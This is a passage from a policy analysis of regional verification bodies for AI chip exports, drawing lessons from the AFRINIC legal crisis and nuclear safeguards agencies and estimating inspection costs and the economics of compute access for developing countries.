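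In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its contract and tried to take the addresses back by ending the company's membership. Cloud Innovation went to court. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings between June 2020 and October 2023, including appeals and claims by other parties, and Cloud Innovation started 32 of them. One sought $1.8 billion in compensation. Judges set aside many of the applications, but a single temporary order could do a lot of harm. In July 2021 Cloud Innovation obtained one that froze money in AFRINIC's bank accounts for 12 weeks before the court cancelled it.

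By 2022 AFRINIC had no functioning board. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed an official receiver to preserve the organisation, hold a board election and get a chief executive appointed, according to ICANN (2023), which coordinates the internet's naming and numbering systems. AFRINIC appealed, and the appeal failed only in October 2024, when the court gave the receiver two months to hold the election, as the NRO, the registries' joint organisation, announced at the time.

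The election took much longer. Members voted in June 2025, but the receiver suspended the vote amid a dispute over powers of attorney and then annulled it. Lindqvist (2025), ICANN's chief executive, warned members in July that signing a power of attorney could give someone else more than a vote in one election. That month Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, according to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) by ISPA, an association of South African internet providers. Members elected a board in September 2025.

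### AFRINIC at the end of 2026

AFRINIC now has a board and is working again, but the crisis isn't over. The receiver applied in October 2025 to end the receivership, and *Good News for Africa’s Internet as AfriNIC Seeks to End Two-Year Receivership* (Sakwa, 2025) reported that the court would hear the application that November. A year later the receiver was still acting. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that he had asked the Mauritian authorities to remove Cloud Innovation from the register of company members, and that Cloud Innovation says a June 2025 court order entitles it to be there. The dispute matters because members of a company may have rights over how it is run.

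The petition to dissolve AFRINIC returns to court in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to take part in the case (AFRINIC, 2026). Meanwhile, AFRINIC has consulted its members on a new constitution and held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November, which Tredger (2026) covered in *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*. A policy on address transfers that AFRINIC adopted in February 2026 prompted another lawsuit within weeks.

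People who know the registry well disagree about what went wrong. Barhoumi and colleagues' interviewees blame its exposure to Mauritian company law, vague bylaws and a weak board, as well as Cloud Innovation's tactics. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) calls those tactics unethical but puts much of the blame on AFRINIC for trying to confine addresses to Africa. Heng, who has an obvious financial interest in the matter, goes further in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* and argues that registries should keep records without controlling who owns addresses or where they go.

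For chips, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. AFRINIC was fairly safe from lawsuits while it only kept records, but became a target when it tried to take back valuable IP addresses. A compliance consortium that trains staff and shares equipment would also be fairly safe, but the regional verification body would be more exposed, because an operator could lose its next shipment if the body reported missing chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,000 H100s are worth $60 million, enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile for the operator.

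Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has promoted a council of government authorities to supervise AFRINIC. The Internet Governance Project objects that this would expose a technical service to politicians without fixing the registry's legal weaknesses. A chip body could hardly exclude governments, because inspections and customs records are government business. But the objection is right that political backing would not have unfrozen AFRINIC's bank accounts, because that required legal protection.

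African networks could keep using their existing addresses while AFRINIC had no board, because internet traffic doesn't need a registry's daily permission. Governed chips with expiring licences would be more vulnerable to such a gap. If a regional body had to approve renewals every 90 days and then lost its board for three years, the chips would slow down or stop unless somebody else could renew the licences.

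### What made some of these bodies credible

The institutions differ mainly in four ways.

| Body | Why members want honest checks | Who confirms the findings | Source of money | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Each country wants to be sure about the other | IAEA, at the same sites | The two governments | Treaty, with immunities |
| Euratom | Members share a nuclear market and want mutual reassurance | IAEA | EU budget | Treaty and EU courts |
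| African Commission on Nuclear Energy | Weaker, since few members have nuclear plants | IAEA does the inspecting | Members' contributions, often unpaid | Treaty |
| AFRINIC | Operators need accurate records, but some profit from moving addresses | No outside body with power to overrule it | Members' fees, which a court could freeze | Ordinary company law |

The most consistent feature of the nuclear bodies is that outsiders confirm their findings. Even wealthy European states with strong courts eventually had to accept this. For chips, the Americans could serve the same purpose by rechecking a sample of sites. Some members will still ask why they should pay for a regional body if the Americans come anyway. ABACC's answer is that regional inspectors do much of the work, know the plants and have a formal say when the two agencies disagree.

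Legal protection is much easier to arrange before a body starts work than once it is in court. A founding treaty could shield a chip body's accounts and records from national courts. But immunity alone would be unfair to an operator that inspectors had wrongly accused. Barhoumi and colleagues' interviewees recommended independent arbitration for AFRINIC, and a chip body would need something similar, with short deadlines so that an operator could not delay every finding for years.

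A regional body's funding also needs more protection than a treaty promise. Argentina and Brazil fund ABACC and must also guarantee its independence. This works for two fairly large countries that both want the agency to survive. If the African Union's 55 members funded a similar body, each could hope that the others would pay. AFRINIC had a steadier income from fees, but kept the money in accounts that a court could freeze.

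The hardest problem for a regional chip body would be motivating its members to inspect each other thoroughly. Brazil and Argentina had good reason to do so because each feared what the other might build. Indonesia doesn't worry much about Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. The United States does, but it would be outside the regional body. If Indonesian inspectors miss 100 chips in Malaysia, Indonesia suffers only if BIS finds out and stops trusting the region's reports. That risk gives Indonesia a real incentive to inspect carefully, but a weaker and less direct one than fear of a neighbour's nuclear weapons.

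The third premise therefore looks plausible but hard to satisfy. The United States once relied on a regional inspectorate alone, Euratom, but its members were mostly close allies with strong institutions. The IAEA later began checking Euratom's findings as well. A new chip body in a region the United States trusts less would probably need outside confirmation of its findings from the start.

### Where chips differ from uranium

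Gomes acknowledges that the nuclear comparison is about functions and institutions and shouldn't be taken literally. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them, so measurement error can't explain a shortfall. If a data centre starts with 2,000 chips, receives 200 and scraps 50, it should have 2,150, and a count of 2,140 means that ten are missing. But uranium is easier to detect after it has been removed, because it leaves traces and smuggled chips leave nothing on a rack for inspectors to swab. ABACC took 56 environmental samples in 2024 to look for such traces.

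Chips also have far more owners than nuclear facilities do. The 75 facilities that ABACC monitors are a known group, and most need large buildings and government permission. A few hundred GPUs can fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and one person can carry several of them. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Nuclear inspectors do something similar, accounting for material from the moment it enters a country's fuel cycle.

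What counts as a "significant quantity" of chips changes over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in a century as it is today. A fixed number of missing chips represents more computing power with each new generation, so a regional body should set its limits in total processing performance, as BIS does, and revise them often. Unlike plutonium, old chips could eventually come off the register.

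Late detection also does more harm. If a chip is useful for five years and inspectors notice it is missing after six months, the smuggler has already had it for a tenth of its useful life, probably when it was most valuable.

The biggest difference between chips and safeguarded uranium is that chips can be used remotely. To make a bomb from the uranium, somebody has to move it or change how a plant operates. A remote renter can use a chip while it sits in its registered rack with its seal intact, and location checks miss this too. AFRINIC has a similar problem because its database shows who holds an IP address, but the holder can let somebody use it on another continent. Measurements in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* link Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses found outside Africa. AFRINIC could find out where addresses were used, but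 that didn't settle whether the use was allowed or give AFRINIC the power to stop it.

Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each take part in one large training run, so inspectors might have to watch relatively small sites. ABACC made 61 design visits in 2024 to check that nuclear plants matched their declared layouts. Chip inspectors could likewise check a data centre's declared network connections, which would help show whether BIS should count two sites as linked. They would still need customer records to find out who was using the machines.

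Cross-inspection, shared seals and cameras, and a second inspector from outside the region should all work for chips, because they depend more on people and buildings than on the physics of uranium. They would be easiest to try where neighbouring countries already have a stake in each other's honesty. Singapore and Malaysia are good candidates, because chips and companies move between them and operators in both need US licences.

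## The staff, laboratories and money that verification needs

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency, could recruit inspectors from two established nuclear industries. A chip verification body in Africa or Southeast Asia would have fewer experienced people to recruit, and it would need money before it had a record to show funders.

### People, laboratories and powers of entry

Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, lists what a regional nuclear inspectorate needs: a robust legal framework, independence from governments, technical capability, procedures compatible with the IAEA's, and steady political and financial support. Marzo was ABACC's secretary, so the list comes from someone who had to run one. For chips, the legal and technical parts would probably include:

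- inspectors who can find chips in a rack and check their attestations;
- a laboratory that can tell whether somebody has altered a chip or its enclosure;
- a right to enter data centres, written into each member's own law;
- secure storage for the secret key with which the body signs its reports;
- evaluators who can test AI models, if members adopt Gomes's broader plan.

The signing key needs the most protection, because a thief who copied it could issue false certificates for the whole region. The body could keep it in a tamper-resistant device that works only when two or three officials from different countries approve. The chips' public keys are not secret, but the body would have to stop anyone from secretly replacing one in the register.

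A chip verification body could use university laboratories instead of building its own. ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear safeguards agency, uses a network of laboratories in both countries, which take part in comparison exercises organised by the IAEA. A chip body might run a similar exercise by sending the same secretly altered chip to two universities and checking whether both detect the change.

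Inspectors may be harder to find than laboratories. In October 2026 ABACC gave ten new Argentine inspectors a five-day general course. A course that short can work if the students already know the industry. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2015* (2017), most of its inspectors at the time had 20 to 30 years of experience, and about half had a master's degree or a doctorate. Nobody has 20 years of experience with today's AI data centres, and most people with five years' experience work for the companies that a chip verification body would inspect.

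### What nuclear inspections cost

ABACC's reports show how much work its inspections take:

| Year | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 110 | 806 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 105 | 949 | 9.0 |
| 2024 | 112 | 543 | 4.8 |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high for 2019 and 2024, because ABACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) and its 2024 report seem to include design visits in the days worked. The drop after 2019 may be partly due to equipment that monitors fuel transfers without an inspector present, although a single large transfer can also change a year's total.

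In 2015 ABACC had a budget of about $5 million, 22 employees and 102 on-call inspectors. The budget works out to roughly $45,000 per inspection, or $6,200 per inspector-day, including the head office, equipment and training. Prices have risen since then.

The IAEA's costs are similar. Marzo puts its regular safeguards budget at around €150 million and says that about 300 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 field verifications the following year. Dividing the budget by the number of verifications gives about €50,000 per verification.

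BIS works on a much smaller scale abroad, with a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

A regional body doesn't automatically save outside inspectors money. Marzo, who has an interest in a larger role for ABACC, calculates that countries already covered by Euratom or ABACC account for about 37% of the IAEA's safeguards costs, though these countries also have a lot of nuclear material to inspect. Marzo also complains that the IAEA has never seriously worked out how to use the regional bodies' findings. The IAEA has not published the standard that a regional system must meet to count as effective, so a regional chip body should ask BIS for such a standard before it hires staff.

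### An estimate for chips

The number of visits a chip body makes depends on how many sites it covers, how often it inspects each one and how many visits a second team repeats. If the second team repeats a fifth of them, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, then:

visits = sites × visits per site × 1.2

cost of visits = visits × person-days per visit × cost per person-day

The table applies this to three invented cases. The first two assume two visits per site each year, slightly more than Grunewald's rate for a data centre with 2,000 chips. Six person-days would allow two inspectors three days each, including travel. The last column assumes three visits per site and ABACC's heavier 2019 workload. The landmark server price is IAPS's later estimate, and the other prices are guesses.

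| Yearly cost | One small state | A region | A large region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Visits, including repeats | 24 | 240 | 1,440 |
| Person-days per visit | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Inspectors, at $1,000 a day with travel | $0.14m | $1.44m | $12.96m |
| Permanent staff, at $100,000 each | $0.80m (8 people) | $2.50m (25) | $8.00m (80) |
| Landmark servers, at $25,000 each | $0.13m (5) | $0.50m (20) | $1.38m (55) |
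| Laboratory examinations, at $10,000 each | $0.10m (10) | $0.50m (50) | $2.00m (200) |
| Register and key storage | $0.25m | $0.50m | $1.00m |
| Office, lawyers and arbitration | $0.25m | $0.50m | $2.00m |
| **Total** | **$1.7m** | **$5.9m** | **$27.3m** |

These totals leave out the cost of setting the body up, testing AI models and fighting the kind of lawsuits that AFRINIC faced.

The regional estimate of $5.9 million is probably too low. It allows about $25,000 per visit, while 240 inspections at ABACC's average cost in 2015 would come to $10.9 million. Counting chips should cost less than measuring uranium, but the estimate also depends on the body borrowing inspectors and paying them only for the days they work. If it employed them full-time, and each spent about 47 days a year in the field, as IAEA inspectors do on average, it would need 31 inspectors. At $100,000 each plus travel,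 that would raise the total to about $8 million. A range of $6–12 million seems reasonable for a region with 100 sites.

The region's verification costs would be small compared with the value of its chips. If each site had 2,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the region's hardware would be worth $6 billion, and verification would cost 0.1–0.2% of that a year. But for a small state with ten sites of 40 chips each, verification would cost about $4,200 per chip a year, or 14% of the purchase price.

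### The Partnership on AI study

Dias says in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that money is only part of the problem. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose working groups include companies, researchers and civil-society organisations, published the study in February 2026. It covers AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Testers, auditors and certification bodies do this work.

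Dias reviewed existing research, consulted the Partnership's working group on assurance and interviewed 20 practitioners from East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. The interviews are good evidence of the obstacles practitioners face, but 20 are too few to show how common each obstacle is. Some interviewees also work for assurance firms, which would benefit from more demand for their services.

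Dias sorts the barriers into three groups, one of which is diversity. Standard tests are often designed for English and the social divisions of rich countries, so a widely used test for biased answers leaves out caste. Indian researchers who adapted it had to revise the questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures before they could begin testing.

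Practitioners lack time, trained colleagues and computing power. Renting GPUs from Google's cloud costs about $500 to $64,000 a month, depending on the hardware. Certification bodies often lack the staff to take on any AI work.

The remaining barriers are legal and political. Few developing countries require assurance, so companies have little reason to pay for it unless foreign customers or regulators demand it. Data-protection law can also be an obstacle. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, turned to expensive techniques that leave data on local devices because removing people's names would not have satisfied the rules. Some governments may also fear that requirements on American companies would provoke retaliatory tariffs.

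Chip inspectors should be easier to share across a region than model evaluators, because they can check serial numbers and count servers without knowing the local language or understanding local prejudices. The shortage of specialists and the fear of retaliation would affect both kinds of work.

Dias recommends that governments use a national assessment of AI risks to decide what to test, choose methods that suit local conditions, invest in skills and equipment, set rules or standards, and cooperate with other countries. Where money is short, Dias would prioritise critical uses such as health care and energy, and checks on how organisations manage AI, which need less computing than tests of the models themselves. This is sensible advice for a ministry with three AI specialists, and it implies that a poor country should probably test the chatbots used in its clinics before it pays for a chip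 laboratory.

### National institutes that test models

Few developing countries had a public institute for this work at the start of 2026. Kenya was the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to Dias, though India and China had their own institutes or agencies. Initial public funding for AI trust and safety was about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025 the British institute received $65 million and the American one $82 million. Salaries are lower in India, so the gap in staff is probably smaller than the gap in funding, but it is still very large.

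A small institute can still contribute knowledge of languages that a rich one lacks. In 2025 Kenya joined eight partners, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, to test AI models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They found that the models' safeguards worked less well outside English and that automatic translation was not good enough for preparing the tests.

Gomes proposes that national institutions both audit attestation logs and test models. The logs look much the same everywhere, so a regional team could audit them. But testing a health chatbot in Kiswahili or Amharic requires people who speak the language and know how patients describe their symptoms.

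Such a centre could be fairly cheap. Dias estimates that evaluating a medium-sized or large model takes at least four to eight GPUs, though the largest models may need dozens. Ten evaluators at an assumed $50,000 each, plus a year's GPU rental at the top of Google's price range, would cost about $1.3 million. But if all 55 African Union members opened a centre, they would cost about $70 million a year in total, more than the British institute's allocation. A few centres that divided the languages among them would make more sense.

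### Pilots in public services

Gomes wants development banks and other donors to start with public services, where the benefits would be most visible and the political drawbacks smallest, but does not name a pilot already running. FlexHEG is still a design, so a first trial would have to rely on landmark servers, site visits and the attestation in existing chips.

Suppose a development bank pays $6 million for 200 chips in two Kenyan hospitals. A verification team on the scale of the table's small state would cost more than $4 million over three years, because it would need nearly all of its permanent staff even for two sites. The bank should therefore judge whether verification is too expensive by the cost of each additional site rather than by this total.

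During the pilot, the organisers could hide five chips and see whether inspectors noticed. They could also record how often chips failed a location check despite being where they were declared to be, and how many hours the hospitals lost to faults in the system.

The hospital project would not show whether verification brings in more chips, because the hospitals would get their chips as part of the project. A trial in Malaysia would be more informative, since local operators there need licences. BIS could agree to consider a regional report with some applications, and both sides could then see whether those applications were decided faster than the others.

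Hospitals may also be the wrong place to start. A 2025 pilot in Singapore paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testers, and Dias reports that acceptable error rates differed sharply between clinical systems and customer-service chatbots. Tolerance for downtime probably differs too. A clinic may not be able to wait a day for somebody to fix a failed attestation, as a university can. If hospitals do take part, their chips should only record and prove at first, with no penalty for a missed check-in.

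The bank would also have to decide whether to offer a loan or a grant. A country might reasonably borrow to buy chips that its hospitals will use, but it is harder to justify borrowing for verification meant to assure the US government that the chips have not been sent to China.

### Keeping staff and independence

One objection is that the people a region trains will leave. Dias describes a persistent brain drain as skilled professionals move to richer countries for better pay and prospects. Chip inspectors who understand attestation could also leave for jobs at nearby data centres.

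Higher pay would help, and a regional body could afford it. Doubling the salaries of all 25 permanent staff would raise the body's estimated cost from $5.9 million to $8.4 million. To do the same, a national agency might have to pay its chip inspectors far more than its other engineers.

ABACC does not employ its inspectors permanently. It called in 55 of its 100 inspectors in 2024, for an average of about ten days of inspection each. They keep their regular careers, and losing one does little damage. A chip body that borrowed engineers from data-centre companies would face conflicts of interest, so it would do better to borrow them from universities and telecoms regulators. Neither is likely to have many people who can examine a chip's firmware, so the body might have to hire those specialists abroad.

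Another worry about outside money is that donors and vendors will decide what the body looks for. Many of the funding sources Dias suggests are foreign governments, development banks and technology companies. Google, for instance, has invested $1 billion in Africa's digital economy, partly in training and research centres. An American grant for chip verification would probably pay for finding chips that had gone to China, but it might not pay for checking whether somebody abroad could disable the chips that remained, which could matter more to the members.

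A verification body can accept foreign help without coming under foreign control. ABACC has worked with the US Department of Energy since 1994, but a commission with equal numbers of Argentines and Brazilians governs it. A chip body could accept training and equipment on similar terms and pay its running costs from fees. With 200,000 registered chips, an annual fee of about $30 per chip would cover the $5.9 million. Owners might avoid registration to escape the fee, so the seller could collect five years of fees at purchase. That would add $150, or half a percent, to the price of a $30,000 chip.

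### What else the money could buy

Verification also competes with more basic needs. According to figures Dias cites, only 38% of Africans had a stable internet connection in 2024, compared with 78% of people in Southeast Asia. Dias adds that in the poorest countries, hunger and ethnic violence naturally take priority over AI assurance.

Even money reserved for AI has attractive uses other than verification. At an assumed price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, $5.9 million would pay for 4.5 megawatts of electricity for a year, enough to run about 3,400 H100s with their servers and cooling. Alternatively, it would buy nearly 200 new H100s. A university whose GPUs sit idle during power cuts would gain more from batteries than from certification that its GPUs have not been moved.

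A development bank's loan or a member government's contribution could pay for either verification or rural broadband. An American grant may be different, because an exporter's security budget would never pay for broadband.

The objection is therefore strongest in places like Kenya, where most buyers don't currently need an American licence and verification mainly protects against future restrictions. It is weaker in Malaysia, where a licence can decide whether a large data centre opens on time. Operators there could pay the fee themselves, without using public money.

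### What pooling saves

Gomes proposes that countries share the cost of verification, and the estimate supports this for small states. Ten countries with ten sites each would spend a total of about $16.7 million a year on separate bodies, or $5.9 million on a joint one. An equal share of the joint body would cost each country about $600,000 a year, compared with $1.7 million for its own body. The larger sum is most of what India initially allocated to AI trust and safety.

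How members divide the bill matters almost as much as its size. If the 55 African Union members split an annual bill of $5.9 million equally, each would owe about $108,000. A country with 40 chips would then pay $2,700 a year per chip. If members paid by the number of chips they have, the same country would owe only about $1,200 a year in total.

Charging members by the number of chips they hold would shift the cost to whichever member has the most. If one country had 60 of the region's 100 sites and paid 60% of the bill, it would owe about $3.6 million. Its own national body would cost about $4 million on the same assumptions, so joining would save it only a tenth. It would also have to admit foreign inspectors and share control with dozens of smaller states. It would probably join only if BIS trusted inspectors from neighbouring countries more than the country's own.

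## What access to chips is worth, and the alternatives to it

A country should pay for verification only if the chips it gets as a result are worth more than what the same money could buy elsewhere. This is the economic part of the fourth premise, that governed chips would leave a country less dependent than its alternatives would. The other part is about who can monitor or stop the chips, and governed chips could leave a country better off in one respect and worse off in the other.

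### Four ways to get the same answers

A health ministry can own chips, rent them by the hour, share a pool of them with other institutions, or buy answers from a company that runs the model. Suppose 5,000 nurses each ask a small AI model ten questions a day, and each answer is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The model then has to produce 25 million tokens a day. A data-centre chip that can produce 5,000 tokens a second when serving many users at once would do this in about 1.4 hours and sit idle for the other 94% of the day.

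The table compares the four options. It is based on a rental price of $3 an hour, $60,000 to buy one chip and run it for four years (including its share of the server, building, power and staff), a pool whose chips are busy 80% of the time, and a service that charges 50 cents per million tokens.

| Option | What the ministry pays for | Cost per year | Who pays for idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own one chip | The whole chip for four years | $15,000 | The ministry |
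| Rent one chip around the clock | 8,760 hours | $26,300 | The ministry |
| Share a pool | About 510 hours | $1,100 | All the members |
| Buy finished answers | 9.1 billion tokens | $4,600 | The provider |

A finished service is in effect a very large pool of chips that someone else runs for profit. It suits small users because the provider can serve customers in São Paulo when demand in Nairobi is low. The ministry's own pool looks even cheaper here, but someone would have to set it up, and hospitals in one time zone tend to be busy at the same time.

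For heavy users, owning a chip can be cheaper than renting one. At a rental price of $3 an hour, an owner breaks even after 20,000 hours of use, or 57% of the four years. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter on computing power in developing countries, quotes a much higher price of $98 an hour for an Amazon machine with Nvidia H100s. Amazon's machines at that price had eight chips, so each chip cost about $12 an hour, and an owner would break even at 14% use. The chapter recommends buying mainly for organisations with steady, predictable work, strict legal requirements and the staff to run the machines. An owner is also stuck with outdated hardware that a cloud provider would replace.

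### Access in return for verification

Many proposals for AI governance offer developing countries technology in exchange for accepting checks. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". It also mentions the needs of developing areas.

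Many developing countries think they got less than this promised. In the mid-1970s the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed among themselves on export restrictions outside the treaty. They became especially reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to treaty members that had passed their inspections. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has complained about such restrictions at successive treaty conferences. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from a rule that applied to treaty members, even though India had never joined the treaty. Developing countries also object that IAEA members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, while the fund for technical help to poorer members depends on voluntary contributions.

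The exporters can reasonably reply that Article IV ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to the promise not to build bombs, and that it doesn't oblige any supplier to make a particular sale. Enrichment plants are also the most dangerous thing to share. Many poor countries had neither the money nor the electricity grid for a large reactor, and the IAEA did help them with cancer treatment and farming. But Article IV guarantees little, since it sets no quantity, price or deadline, and no independent body decides whether a refusal was fair.

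Article IV is vague, but it has lasted more than fifty years. The AI Diffusion Rule was much more specific, setting quotas in units of computing power, but it was one government's regulation and BIS dropped it within months. A useful agreement on chips would need numbers like those in the Diffusion Rule and a legal form that is harder to withdraw. It could state how much computing power a verified country may import each year, how quickly officials must decide on an application, and who hears an appeal.

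Developing countries also have less to offer than they did in the nuclear bargain. A state that could have built a bomb gave the nuclear powers something they cared about a lot by agreeing not to. A country with 40 AI chips gives up almost nothing by letting inspectors count them, so an exporter has little reason to offer much in return. Malaysia, which hosts large data centres and worries American officials, has more to offer. Exporters also have an interest in a deal. Sastry and colleagues point out that barriers to trade in computing power could slow growth in an industry that has benefited greatly from open trade.

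Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which an eligible country can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. A similar reserve of cloud computing time, held by several providers in different countries, could serve a hospital system that lost its supplier. It would probably cost far less than giving every country its own chips, because few countries would need it at once.

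### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

Published proposals differ in what they would share. "Chips for Peace", proposed by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe in 2024, is the closest to the nuclear bargain. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that accept the same safety commitments, and coordinate export controls so that others could not undercut them. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 idea from researchers at Oxford, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later make.

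A recipient country could get money, finished AI or computing power, and only computing power located in its territory would require checks on where the chips are. An American company can give Kenya's hospitals free access to a model that runs in Virginia, with no need for landmark servers or inspectors in Nairobi. For an exporter worried about smuggling, this is the safest way to keep a promise of "access", and it could also be the most valuable option for the hospitals. But it would not give a Kenyan university computing power to train its own model, and the company could end the arrangement. A government that signs such a deal should therefore ask for it to specify the kind of access.

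Developing countries are also calling for a greater role in shaping the rules, according to a Reuters report that Dunya News carried in September 2026, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*.

### What one hour on a chip costs

A country with cheap electricity would find it hard to avoid these negotiations by selling computing power, as the arithmetic of a single chip shows.

A $30,000 chip used 80% of the time for four years runs for about 28,000 hours, so the hardware costs about $1.07 per hour of use. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or 1.3 including its share of the server and cooling. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 5 to 9 cents per hour, so free electricity would cut the combined cost of hardware and electricity by at most about 8%.

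Keeping the chip in use matters more than cheap electricity. At 70% use, the hardware cost rises to $1.22 per hour of use, an increase larger than the whole electricity bill. At 20%, it rises to $4.28. A data centre with very cheap hydropower but too few customers can easily cost more per hour of use than a fully booked one with expensive power.

The example leaves out buildings, networks, staff and interest. Lokshin mentions a $4 billion investment in Armenia that includes 50,000 GPUs, or $80,000 per GPU, so these costs can exceed the price of the chip. Some of them, such as construction and interest, do vary between countries.

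### Lokshin's model of trade in computing power

Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, built a trade model of this market in July 2026, calibrated for 85 countries. In this Ricardian model, countries specialise in what they can produce at relatively low cost. Each country's production cost depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre, and its capacity limits how much it can sell. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, because selling power below cost makes a country look like a cheaper producer than it is. Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the unit cost, which explains why production costs vary by only 12–20%.

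The model then adds the costs of selling abroad. Training can take place almost anywhere, but distance reduces the value of inference, because users have to wait for each answer. Lokshin treats this delay as an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the shipment melted on the way. There is also a sovereignty premium for each pair of countries, an extra cost that represents the buyer's distrust of the seller's country. In simplified form:

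delivered cost = production cost × (1 + delay cost) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

If an hour of computing costs $1.00 to produce in the cheapest country, it costs $1.12 to $1.20 in the most expensive one. A 20% premium added by the buyer therefore cancels the cheapest country's entire advantage, even before accounting for any delay. When Lokshin adds these premiums to the model, distrust between developing-country producers and OECD buyers eliminates nearly all of these exports.

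Financing has a similar effect, because large cloud companies from rich countries can raise money cheaply, while a local operator in a developing country may pay ten percentage points more a year. Lokshin calculates that this gap adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A rough check gives a similar figure. An operator who owes an average of $15,000 on a $30,000 chip would pay an extra $1,500 a year in interest, or $0.21 for each hour the chip is busy.

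Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for fewer than 4,000 H100s, and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most investment among developing countries, are in the middle of the cost ranking. Lokshin concludes that the constraint on exporters is institutional credibility: data rules that courts will enforce, stable regulation, power contracts that investors believe, access to finance, and good relations with the buyers' governments.

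The narrow range of production costs is the best-supported part of this argument, because anyone can check that a chip costs much the same in Bishkek and Boston. The effect of distrust is harder to measure, because a sovereignty premium doesn't appear on an invoice and a modeller has to estimate it from other evidence. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists inputs that include percentile ranks for the rule of law and regulatory quality, and an index of grid reliability based partly on scores the author assigned. Because costs are so close, a modest change in the premium could decide whether a country exports at all. But the investment pattern supports the same conclusion without the model. Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues' *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) also finds that institutional quality, policy and risk help determine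 which countries specialise in cloud services.

### Could verification make buyers less distrustful?

Lokshin's results suggest that verification might have a benefit unrelated to export licences. If distrust keeps customers away, a credible inspector might bring them back. This is an inference, since the model includes no verification body and nobody has measured the effect of one.

Checking where chips are would do little for most customers. A German bank that rents machines in Kenya already knows where they are. It worries that the operator might read its data, that a court might not enforce the contract or that the power might fail. Confidential computing could help protect the data, and a regional body could confirm that the operator had set it up properly. But inspecting chips can't make Kenya's courts or power grid more reliable.

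Lenders may be a better audience, because a bank that finances 2,000 chips would want to know that its collateral is still in the building and that the borrower is not about to lose access to American hardware. A regional body could be funded by an annual fee of about $30 per chip, or 0.4 cents per hour of use. If Lokshin's estimate applies evenly, each percentage point off the interest rate saves 2.9 cents an hour, so the fee would pay for itself if inspections lowered the rate by only 0.15 points. In a very small state, a national verification body would cost $4,200 per chip a year, or 60 cents per hour of use, which no plausible fall in interest rates would cover.

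### How much governments should spend

Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global Development in November 2026, advises indebted governments against costly AI industrial policies and warns that they often measure the full cost poorly.

Subsidies for data centres can have hidden costs. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes tax exemptions and discounted electricity for data centres in Uzbekistan, and a tax holiday in India until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. A discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $26 million a year, which might never appear in a budget as spending on AI.

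The same report calls the pursuit of AI sovereignty a potential "development trap". When countries each build their own chips, models and data centres, they split the market and lose economies of scale. Each national version becomes more expensive, and small countries suffer most. Unlike a company, a government that has staked its reputation on a data centre can't move the project abroad when residents object. The report recommends diversifying suppliers, using open models and negotiating together with other countries.

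The World Bank supports some public spending on computing power. Its *Compute* chapter argues that markets can provide too little, because a start-up or university that learns to use AI also benefits others who did not pay for it. It supports targeted subsidies for researchers and small companies, partnerships with private firms and shared regional centres. South Korea, for example, has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000. At $3 an hour per chip, that would buy 11,000 hours, or eight chips for 57 days, which is plenty to adapt a model but far too little to train a large one. Several Chinese cities have promised vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000.

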